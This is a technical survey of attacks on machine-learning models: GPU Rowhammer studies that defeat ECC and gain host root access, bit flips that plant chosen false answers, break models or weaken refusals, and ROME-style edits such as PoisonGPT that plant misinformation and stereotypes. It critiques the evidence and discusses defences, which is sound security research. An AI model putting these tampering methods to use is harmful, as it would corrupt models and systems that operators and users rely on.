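Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that GPUHammer tested only one card and only degraded a neural network. Their attack and the one Wan presents in *GeForge* both let an ordinary program read and write the host's main memory, but only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings.

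GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it also exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Lin and colleagues used it to gain root access (full administrator control) on the host. Like the other two attacks, it needs ECC to be off.

GPUBreach could also damage a model without changing its weights. The researchers changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while the library was in graphics memory, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent. Running times changed by less than 7 percent. They call this attack stealthy because users can't see the code on the card, but users would soon notice such a large drop in accuracy.

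This kind of control is far more useful than a bit flip for changing a model's weights. A program that can write to all of the card's memory can set any weight to any value, and can change millions of them, without relying on weak cells. It can therefore make the rank-one edits described earlier, which alter nearly every number in a matrix and so can't be made with a few dozen flips. The attacker also doesn't need to know the model in advance, since GPUBreach also let the researchers copy a language model's weights out of the card.

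ECC does not detect such a change, because the card computes matching check bits whenever a program writes a new value. The altered weight is therefore valid data, and no error counter increases. An attacker with root access on the host can also edit the model file and the program that checks it, and a changed file survives a restart.

### GPUThor

In the GPUThor study, Lin and colleagues disturbed the target rows up to 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer had. They tested four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. Their paper compares the results with the counts from the earlier papers:

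| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

At the A5000's rate, about one in every 23,000 bits flips. The most productive Rowhammer attack on ordinary DDR4 memory that the paper cites reached about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so the gap in flip rates between graphics memory and main memory has nearly closed.

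Flips per bank are easier to compare across attacks than total flips. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 GeForge flips on an A6000, about 25 times GPUHammer's eight. The two attacks caused about the same number of flips per bank, so GeForge must have covered many more banks.

GPUThor's abstract reports 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks, but both figures compare its best card, the A5000, with earlier results from the A6000. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also ran GPUHammer's method on all four of their cards. On the A6000, GPUHammer produced 22 flips and GPUThor 57,247, about 2,600 times as many. On the A5000, the counts were 658 and 94,389, a ratio of only 143. The A5000 was much more prone to flips, and GPUHammer's original test, on a single A6000, had understated the danger.

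More flips also make attacks faster. On the A6000 with ECC off, an attack on the card's memory tables took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. ECC could not have repaired these errors, but it was off during the count.

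The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly states that the attack beat ECC on all four cards.

The August results, as The Hacker News reported them, covered one bank of the A6000. A day of hammering with ECC on caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one silent error. The November conference version covers four banks, with 94 detected errors (an average of 23.5 per bank per day) and one silent error.

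Lin and colleagues still gained root access to the host using the silent error, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors can also work, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it finds one, and programs can use the corrupted data during that time. This method requires the IOMMU to be off, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for it. Preparing the attack took about four days with ECC on, compared with less than a minute with it off.

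ECC is still a serious obstacle to changing the weights directly. The same card that had 57,247 flips with ECC off had one silent error with ECC on, and the attacker does not choose where such an error falls. The weaker A5000 would probably do worse, but nobody has published a test of it with ECC on. ECC is a weaker barrier to taking over the machine, because one well-placed error can be enough.

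### Reading the error counters

The ratio of 94 detected errors to one silent error suggests that an operator who watches the counters should see many alarms before any hidden damage. On these cards, each detected error stops every running program and forces a reset. The card also retires the damaged row and replaces it with a spare, but it has only eight spares per bank. The A6000 reported that it had run out of spares within 18 hours.

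But the ratio is based on one silent error. If the errors were independent, the true share of silent errors could plausibly be between about 0.03 and 6 percent. The August figures, with one silent error in 12, would have suggested a much higher share than the later ones. A silent error may, by chance, come before any detected one. The researchers also found a way to locate usable combinations of weak bits without causing a detected error during the search. An operator who waits for uncorrectable errors may therefore see none before the attack succeeds.

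Corrected errors give an earlier warning. The A6000 had roughly 1,000 flips for every double flip with ECC off. Turning ECC on would make most of these isolated flips show up as corrected errors, provided that something reads the affected memory. Lin and colleagues agree that a sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack.

The card logs a silent error as one more successful correction, so the operator can't tell it from the harmless entries around it. The error is therefore recorded, although The Next Web writes that it "leaves no trace". NVIDIA's logs also don't give the positions of corrected bits, so the operator can't use them to find which weights to check.

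The counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections and then mostly stops rising, so an operator who looks only for new errors could mistake a stuck counter for a card with no new errors. The sensible response to an unexplained jump in the count is to stop the model, find out who was using the card, and reload the weights from a file whose hash has been checked on another machine. If the attacker may already control the host, reloading on that host does not show that the weights are intact.

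### Which cards and memory types failed

Published tests cover only a small part of NVIDIA's range. Graphics memory is soldered to the card, so researchers have to buy or rent another card to test another set of chips.

| Memory | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips in GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | 1,171 flips in GeForge |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, several Ada workstation cards | No flips in GPUThor |
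| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips in GPUThor |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips in GPUThor |
| HBM | A100 | No flips in GPUHammer |

Tom's Hardware also reports that, in spring 2026 tests, most of the 25 GDDR6 cards proved vulnerable, but none of the newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 did.

None of these studies reports a Rowhammer flip on a data-center card (the A10, L4, L40, A30 or A100). This is limited evidence that those cards are safe, because GPUThor tested only one gigabyte on each card without flips, using patterns developed on the four vulnerable models. The paper suggests that the cards without flips may have a different built-in defense that a more sophisticated attack could defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. HBM can be vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests that flipped bits in HBM2 chips after around 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,000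 for the A6000.

The GPUThor paper argues that privilege escalation could work on an A100 if an attacker could cause triple flips, because the card's ECC has the same weakness to them. No one has shown such flips on an A100. The card can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which limits crashes. The Next Web, citing another outlet, omits the condition and reports that privilege escalation "can still work" on the A100.

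The GPUHammer website reports no tests of the newer H100, which has HBM3, or the RTX 5090, which has GDDR7. Its assessment, based on their design, is that the additional ECC inside their memory chips probably hides single flips. In 2025 the website included a warning that future attacks with multi-bit flips might get past such protection, and a year later GPUThor got past the card-level ECC of the A6000.

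### Chosen answers and NVIDIA's current advice

None of these demonstrations redirected a model's answers. GPUHammer degraded image classifiers by changing a weight, and GPUBreach did so by changing library code. GPUThor crashed cards and gained control of a host. It reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge took control of the host and mentions no effect on a model's output. GPUBreach does cite separate work that used bit flips to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse.

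No demonstration yet covers the complete attack, in which an ordinary user of a shared card makes a model give one chosen wrong answer but otherwise behave normally. GPUBreach and GPUThor show that the necessary access is possible on an A6000, but not that anyone has used it for this purpose. An attacker would also have to work out which weights to change.

According to The Next Web, NVIDIA issued a new notice on August 21, 2026, and says GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarized the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, and verifying that the IOMMU restricts the card. It also advises operators to watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows, to review who shares each card, and to use data-center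 products where they need more assurance.

OSG adds that operators should not treat ECC as a complete defense by itself, and that a driver update alone does not fully solve a hardware problem. The advice to use the IOMMU is also incomplete, since GPUBreach and the silent error in GPUThor both led to root access with it on. Better input checks in the driver could close the route that GPUBreach used to reach the host, but they would not stop flips from damaging weights on the card. To prevent that damage, Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes its neighbors in time, both of which would require new hardware.

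## Bit flips in language models

Most published bit-flip attacks on language models are degradation attacks. The closest attempt at redirection is *TFL*, released in February 2026 by Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan of Arizona State University. They describe it as the first bit-flip attack to plant chosen answers in a language model.

### Two questions with chosen false answers

TFL had two target questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. Guo and colleagues wanted each model to name either John Adams or William Henry Harrison as the president and Mount Chimborazo as the mountain.

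The researchers' search favors bit flips that make the words of the false answer more probable and penalizes flips that damage the model's performance on unrelated material, usually questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers also gave the search two similar questions per target that the model should keep answering correctly. The search picks one flip at a time and continues from the altered model until both false answers appear or it reaches 50 flips. It rejects any flip that would push a weight outside the range of values already in its layer, because enormous values can crash the program. Finding each flip took six to nine minutes on a server with two data-center graphics cards.

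When the researchers removed the penalty and searched all the layers of a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the attack used all 50 of its flips without succeeding and left the model solving 4 percent of a set of school math problems. With the penalty, the attack succeeded with nine flips, and the model solved 62 percent.

In the main tests, the search covered only the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last vector x into a score for every token. Each row belongs to one token, so changing the jth weight in the row for "William" by δ changes the score of "William" by δ·x_j and leaves every other score unchanged. This makes the output layer convenient for a narrow change, but the change still affects the score of "William" in every sentence where x_j is large.

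The attack produced both false answers in all three models, in bfloat16 and in 8-bit form. It took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in the DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Likely and unlikely false answers

The researchers chose John Adams and William Henry Harrison from the names that the models already ranked among their top 20 candidates. At the point where Llama would write "George", that token had a score of 26.4, "John" had 17.4, and the first token of "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name, had 10.3. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores, so "George" was about 8,000 times as probable as "John" and about 10 million times as probable as the start of "Sakiko".

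The wider gap takes more flips to close and does more harm. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with scores after the attack on reading comprehension (DROP), math problems (GSM8K) and factual questions (TriviaQA):

| False answer | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 75% | 84% | 49% |
| Sakiko | 8 | 69% | 68% | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 78% | 83% | 62% |
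| "Mount Anon" (invented) | 14 | 59% | 61% | 36% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
| Sakiko and "Mount Anon" | 32 | 52% | 60% | 32% |

An attacker who wants a specific false answer may therefore have to work much harder than one who will accept any plausible mistake.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage to unrelated answers as minor or almost absent, but they give no scores for the untouched models on these three tests. Their own figures suggest a substantial loss of factual knowledge. Qwen scored 62 percent on TriviaQA with only the answer about the mountain changed, so the untouched model presumably scored at least about that much. With both answers planted, it scored 48 percent. The 8-bit Llama model scored 36 percent after TFL and, in the same comparison, 61 percent after 50 flips by a different method with a different goal. Many trivia answers are people's names,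 and raising the score of "William" everywhere may spoil some of them. TFL looks weakest at leaving other facts alone, which a covert change to one fact would have to do.

The results also vary between models. When the search covered all layers of Llama, four flips produced the false answers but left the model with 6 percent on TriviaQA and zero on the math problems. In Qwen, searching every layer made little difference for the likely answers and did less damage for the unlikely ones. Protecting only the output layer did not stop the attack on Qwen either, but it raised the number of flips from four to 17 in the 8-bit model and from three to five in bfloat16. Small differences between the two formats mean little here, because the paper labels what appears to be the same four-flip result as 8-bit in one table and as bfloat16 in others.

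Guo and colleagues report no tests with reworded questions, follow-up questions or other languages. It is therefore unclear whether the Qwen model that names Harrison as the first president would also name him when asked who was president before John Adams.

### What TFL did on real memory

After the search, the researchers used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules, and they also tested an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. They found about 5.5 million bits that could flip, split almost evenly between flips from 0 to 1 and flips from 1 to 0. They say they made the chosen flips on this hardware, but they don't report the model's answers or test scores afterward, or how many unintended flips occurred.

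None of the three models would have fit in the desktop's 8 gigabytes of memory alongside an operating system, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes in 8-bit form and 16 in bfloat16. A program can load part of a model at a time, so the flips may well have been real, but the published scores are best read as the effect of flips made in software.

Later papers widen the range of targets. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to change a model's attitude to a topic instead of a single answer. In their examples, the altered model favors Coca-Cola over Pepsi or casts doubt on climate change. They report limited effects on other subjects. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies bit-flip attacks to agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers have also reported that bit flips can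 weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### One flip that breaks the whole model

In September 2025, five months before TFL, the same three researchers published *SBFA*, which describes an attack meant only to damage a model. They tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. In bfloat16, a single flip reduced every model's score from 53–77 percent to zero on MMLU and from 83–96 percent to zero on SST-2. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on SST-2, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. When the researchers restricted the attack to 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three needed between three and seven.

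These results are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions. The flips were simulated. The attacker needs the model's full weights, and finding a flip took 18 minutes for the largest model.

Larger models were not obviously better protected. Out of 100 shortlisted bits, Guo and colleagues found 15 in Qwen3-4B that could each push its MMLU score below the level of random guessing, and 40 in Qwen3-14B. In Llama, many of the critical bits were in one feed-forward matrix near the start of the model, but the researchers still found 18 when they excluded that matrix.

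The damage also spread across tasks, whereas TFL needs it to stay contained. Flips chosen for their effect on MMLU reduced two models' scores to zero on math problems and film reviews. On school science questions, Llama's score fell from 79 to 32 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 83 to 41 percent.

A later test by Wang and colleagues gives a better idea of how common such bits are. They took the 64 bits that each of five search methods ranked highest in each of three models, and flipped them one at a time. SBFA was not among the methods, and most of the five were designed to flip several bits together. Of the 960 flips, 747 reduced exam accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value. The other 213 were spread unevenly, with 123 in Mistral-7B, 85 in Llama 2-7B and five in Gemma-2-2B. A bit can therefore rank near the top of a search and still have little effect by itself, and a result from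 one model is a poor guide to another.

### Flips in downloadable model files

People who run language models on their own computers often download them in GGUF, a format that packs a compressed model into a single file. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (October 2025) searched such files for single bits that, when flipped, cause factual errors, weaker reasoning or harmful replies. They selected five bits for each type of failure. They reported that the bits chosen for factual errors produced factual or logical mistakes in 85.6 percent of samples, and that those chosen to weaken reasoning did so in 78.3 percent.

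Much of this effect looks like general damage rather than control over the kind of failure. Flipping the bits chosen to produce harmful replies left average accuracy at 5 percent, compared with 57 percent after random flips. The description of the experiment also mentions units of 500 flips, so it is unclear how many of the results come from a single flip.

Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand bit flips better. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4 percent for one with 70 billion. But if both models use the same number format, 5,000 flips affect a 47 times larger share of the smaller model's bits. SBFA, which looked for the most damaging single flip, found no such advantage for larger models.

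They also claim to have physically attacked a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model through an ordinary remote login to the victim's computer. They report flipping the chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and reducing accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. If correct, this would be a more complete demonstration than TFL's, but the figures are hard to accept. Their results list 35,460 flips of one target bit in one round at 464 per second, so the round lasted about 76 seconds. If the memory refreshed its rows every 64 milliseconds, that round contained fewer than 1,200 refresh periods, and a flipped bit normally keeps its new value until a program rewrites it. The figure may count attempts instead of flips. Some of the steps they describe also normally require administrator rights, which they say the attacker doesn't have.

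### Answers that do not end

Groundhog, published in August 2026, tries to make a model's answers longer without making them wrong. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many small subnetworks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mixtral, for instance, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

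A model ends its answer by producing a special token. Lin and colleagues compared the experts active at that point with those active during the rest of the text, and found a small group that was active mainly at the end. They then flipped bits in the router so that it would stop selecting those experts. They used about three flips per expert and targeted between two and 40 experts, depending on the model and method.

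Mixtral gives the clearest result. When the attack targeted 37 of its experts, its output grew to about 26 times the normal length when it sorted news stories and 51 times when it judged film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 80 percent on the news stories and rose from 81 to 92 percent on the reviews. On a longer writing task, summarizing conversations, its score fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The researchers stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so "infinite" in the paper's title means reaching that limit.

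Other models fared worse. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on film reviews fell from 92 to 2 percent after flips aimed at only six experts. Its output also lengthened the most, so the most extreme increase in length did not preserve the model's answers. The size of that increase is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 87 times the normal length, but the results table lists an increase of 87,300 percent, or 874 times the normal length. One of the two figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.

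Lin and colleagues also tried the idea on a coding agent, switching the experts off directly rather than flipping bits. The agent ran to its step limit on all ten tasks. They acknowledge that a cap on answer length limits the cost of each request, but the cap leaves the router damaged. Software that detects repetitive text can stop a loop but may also interrupt legitimately repetitive answers.

### How much the attacker has to know

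TFL, SBFA and Groundhog all assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but they are harder to get if, for example, a hospital has trained an open model further on its own records and keeps the result private.

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker knows only the victim model's architecture, meaning the arrangement and size of its layers. The attacker obtains a public model with the same architecture, uses public text to find its sensitive positions, and flips the same positions in the victim. The search uses unusually large values inside the model instead of gradients, which cuts the memory needed for an 8-billion-weight Llama model from about 68 to 34 gigabytes.

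In 4-bit models, the attack required between one and 24 bit flips. One flip in Llama 2-7B lowered its MMLU score from 39.5 to 23.5 percent, about the level of guessing, and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14 to 665. The search found nearly the same positions with each of four public datasets.

The attack also has a targeted version, which pushes a model toward answer C in a multiple-choice test. Its success rate was 100 percent in Llama 2-7B with two flips and about 90 percent in two other models. For this version, the attacker also needs the test questions. The goal is much cruder than TFL's, because a model that answers C to everything is useless.

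The evidence does not fully support the claim that the attacker needs only the architecture. Almalky and colleagues report results for public models, but no separate test on a victim whose weights differ from the copy used in the search. Wang and colleagues ran part of that test. They chose positions in three language models and flipped the same positions in nine models that each combine one of the three with image recognition and may have different weights. With the *Invisible Hands* method, four of 64 positions halved the accuracy of the Llama-based models, one did so in the Mistral-based models, and none did in the Gemma-based ones. All 64 positions chosen by another method at least halved accuracy in the Llama-based models.

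Some sensitive positions therefore survive further training. But all these victim models descend from the model that the researchers searched. None of these studies tested a model with the same architecture trained separately from scratch, so in practice the attacker needs to know which public model the victim came from.

### Flips in the cache of earlier tokens

A language model can also give altered answers when every weight is correct. To avoid repeating work, a server keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. If many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the serving program vLLM stores the results for that text once and reuses them for all of those requests.

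In an April 2026 study, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in this shared copy. Depending on the bit, between 20 and 92 percent of the requests that used the copy produced different output. In 120 trials, the output of requests that began with a different text never changed. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests, because vLLM never rechecks the results it has stored.

Many of the changed answers differed only in wording. In one example, a list of suitable names for an atom had "Oxygen" where the original had "Helium". The researchers measured how much the text had changed, not whether it had become false. The attack can target particular users, but the researchers did not try to produce a chosen answer, so they have not shown that it can control what those users read.

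Checking the weights would not reveal such a flip, so Yamamoto and Matsuura hashed each stored block and checked the hash before every reuse. This caught all 120 flips in their test, with no false alarms and no measurable slowdown. They measured speed while running one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. They expect a larger slowdown on ordinary graphics cards, where each check would have to copy data off the card.

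### Simulated flips and real memory

The studies differ so much in their goals that a small number of flips means little by itself:

| Study | Goal | Flips | Simulated or physical | Access assumed | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TFL* | Two chosen false answers | 3–14 for likely answers, 32 for unlikely ones | Physical flips on DDR3 and DDR4, but no separate results | Full weights; a program on the same machine | No untouched scores; 36–52% on TriviaQA afterward for likely answers |
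| *SBFA* | General failure | 1, or up to 7 in 8-bit weights | Simulated | Full weights | MMLU from 53–77% to zero in bfloat16 |
| Yan and colleagues (model files) | Errors, weak reasoning or harmful replies | 1–3 in the physical test | Physical flips claimed, with doubtful figures | Model file; ordinary remote login | Accuracy from 73.5% to zero |
| Lin and colleagues (Groundhog) | Longer answers | About 6–120 | Simulated | Full weights; a shared machine | Small on some tasks, near-total on others |
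| Almalky and colleagues | General failure | 1–24 in 4-bit models | Simulated | Architecture and a related public model | Close to guessing |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | Altered answers for users who share a text | 1 | Simulated | A program on the same graphics card | Accuracy not measured |

The main objection to this research is that most of it assumes an attacker can flip any bit at will. In real memory, only weak cells flip. In the modules used for TFL, at most about one bit in 12,500 could flip, and about half of those would flip in the wrong direction for any given purpose. Suppose a model has 40 bits that could each ruin it, as SBFA found in Qwen3-14B, and those bits are placed at random in such memory. The chance that at least one of them could flip in the right direction is below 0.2 percent. For an attack that needs four particular flips, the chance is practically zero. The attacker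 therefore needs some control over where the weights sit in memory, as in *DeepHammer*, and must avoid the kind of unintended flips that spoiled backdoors in image classifiers. None of the studies in the table measures the effect of unintended flips on a language model.

In one answer to this objection, Wang and colleagues argue that one flip is easier to achieve than many. This is true, but the TFL results suggest that the advantage mostly helps attackers who want to cause damage. One flip was enough to produce a single likely false answer, while producing two unlikely ones took 32 flips.

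Guo and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed Rowhammer defenses, including error correction and the protective refreshes built into DDR4. On DDR5, the newest generation they discuss, an early attack succeeded on only one of ten modules, but later work produced flips reliably. This supports the view that flips will remain possible on new hardware, but it does not show that an attacker can flip the right bits in a language model, particularly one on a graphics card with error correction turned on.

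Lin and colleagues list their strong assumptions and the lack of a complete hardware demonstration among the limitations of Groundhog.

Yamamoto and Matsuura defend simulation as a way to measure the worst case before anyone can carry out the attack. They divide a real attack on the cache into three parts: finding out whether a text is in the cache, reaching its physical location, and flipping the bit. Other researchers have demonstrated the first and last parts, but nobody has shown how to reach a chosen block of the shared, long-lived cache. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent the developers of vLLM a patch with their hash check. The developers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. The two researchers still recommend adding the check now, since it has little overhead and would also catch accidental memory errors.

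## PoisonGPT and the editing of single facts

A Rowhammer attacker can use only the bits that a memory chip happens to flip, but someone who edits a model file can set every weight to any value and then pass the file on to other people. In July 2023, the company Mithril Security did this with an open language model, which then named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, as the first man on the Moon instead of Neil Armstrong.

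### A false answer under a look-alike name

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a published knowledge-editing method, to make the model complete the sentence "The first man who landed on the moon was" with "Yuri Gagarin". They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

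Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the group's real name, so the trick relied on users overlooking the missing letter. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a notice that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but no mention of the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security revealed what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin do not report that anyone downloaded the model by mistake.

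Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on the ToxiGen benchmark, found a difference of only 0.1 percent in accuracy, and concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests whether a model recognizes hateful statements about minority groups, so a false answer about the Moon landing should barely affect the score. The result shows that the edit did not wreck the model, but it is weak evidence about the model's other knowledge. Huynh and Hardouin also claim that the model answers every other prompt accurately, but they give only one example, an unrelated question. Asking who was second on the Moon would have been a harder test. Mithril Security was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

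### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to understand how language models store facts, and tested their theory by trying to change one fact at a time.

The method works on a feed-forward block, which contains two matrices. The first matrix, followed by a simple function, turns the incoming vector into a vector k. The second matrix, W, turns k into an output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues call k a key and v a value because they treat the block as a lookup table. When the model processes the last token of a name such as "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries the information retrieved about it. Their experiments suggested that this happens in the middle layers, although researchers still debate how well such experiments can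 locate a fact.

To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME first computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging over about 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its general description of the Space Needle much the same. Finally, it replaces W with a matrix that turns k\* into v\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

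Here v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix C summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, the edited matrix changes the usual values least, as measured by the sum of squared errors. The change is rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this can reveal the edited layer.

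A small example shows where side effects come from. Suppose that keys and values have only two entries, that W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and that the formula omits C. The edit should turn the key (1, 0) into the value (3, 1). The old value was (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 1). The new matrix adds (2, 1) multiplied by the first entry of whatever key it receives:

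| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as the edited key, so the edit also moves its value by 0.6 times (2, 1), or (1.2, 0.6), which was not intended. In a real model, the value for a subject whose key resembles the Space Needle's may likewise move toward the value for Paris.

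Including C reduces but cannot eliminate the problem by steering the change away from common keys. A layer handles far more subjects than a key has entries, so the subjects' keys cannot all be at right angles to one another.

### How precisely ROME changes a fact

To test the method, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and related questions. They edited 2,000 of these statements, one at a time, into GPT-J, the model later used for PoisonGPT. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They also asked about neighbors, other subjects for which the old answer is still correct. For the Space Needle, these would be other places in Seattle.

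| Method | False answer preferred | False answer preferred in rewordings | True answer preferred for neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Training one layer on the new statement | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on the change to each weight | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, which trains a second network to make edits | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

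Of these methods, only ROME carried the false answer over to reworded questions without spoiling the answers to most neighbor questions. Even so, the model answered about four fewer neighbor questions correctly per 100. The test is also lenient, since it compares only two possible answers and does not require the model to write either.

An edit can also lead to other false claims in longer texts. After GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, was edited to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, it wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though the edit contained neither claim. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model produces plausible new claims that are probably false, so someone who plants one error may get several more. They also had 15 volunteers compare texts from models with 50 different edits. The volunteers found ROME's texts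 more consistent with the new facts than those from the limited training method, but somewhat less fluent.

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. PoisonGPT might therefore still have described Neil Armstrong correctly when a question began with his name, but Huynh and Hardouin do not report such a test. Meng and colleagues had already warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

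### Planting misinformation and bias

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested this kind of misuse on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They created a dataset, EditAttack, with common false claims such as "Vaccines contain microchips" and specialist ones such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". Osteoblasts are cells that build bone, and myelination is the coating of nerve fibers. Besides ROME, they tried training a single layer and adding the false claim to the prompt, which changes no weights.

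After a ROME edit, the models gave the false answer this often:

| Model | Common claim: direct question | Reworded | Synonym for the subject | Specialist claim: direct question | Reworded | Synonym for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 70% | 72% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 40% | 55% | 83% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 49% | 13% |
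| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 32% | 23% | 53% | 38% | 6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 47% | 49% | 80% | 61% | 13% |

In the synonym test, a question might ask about "immunizations" instead of "vaccines". Many edits failed this test, so the same model could repeat the falsehood to one user and answer another normally. The rates for reworded questions are also far below the 99 percent that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-J. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues judged the answers the models actually wrote.

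The researchers conclude that common claims are easier to plant than specialist ones. But with ROME, that difference is consistent only for synonyms. When the question was direct, planting specialist claims in Alpaca and Vicuna succeeded more often than planting common ones.

Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes, such as the claim that a poor performer in math is female. In Llama 3, ROME raised the share of biased answers about the planted claims from 44 to 92 percent for gender and from 15 to 100 percent for race. The spacing of the percentages implies small samples of 25 questions on gender and 27 on race, so each answer changes the result by about four percentage points.

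A single planted stereotype also affected unrelated answers. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a test in which the unbiased answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A ROME edit about gender made Llama 3's answers more biased about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, on average over five such edits. Adding the biased sentence to the prompt had much less effect.

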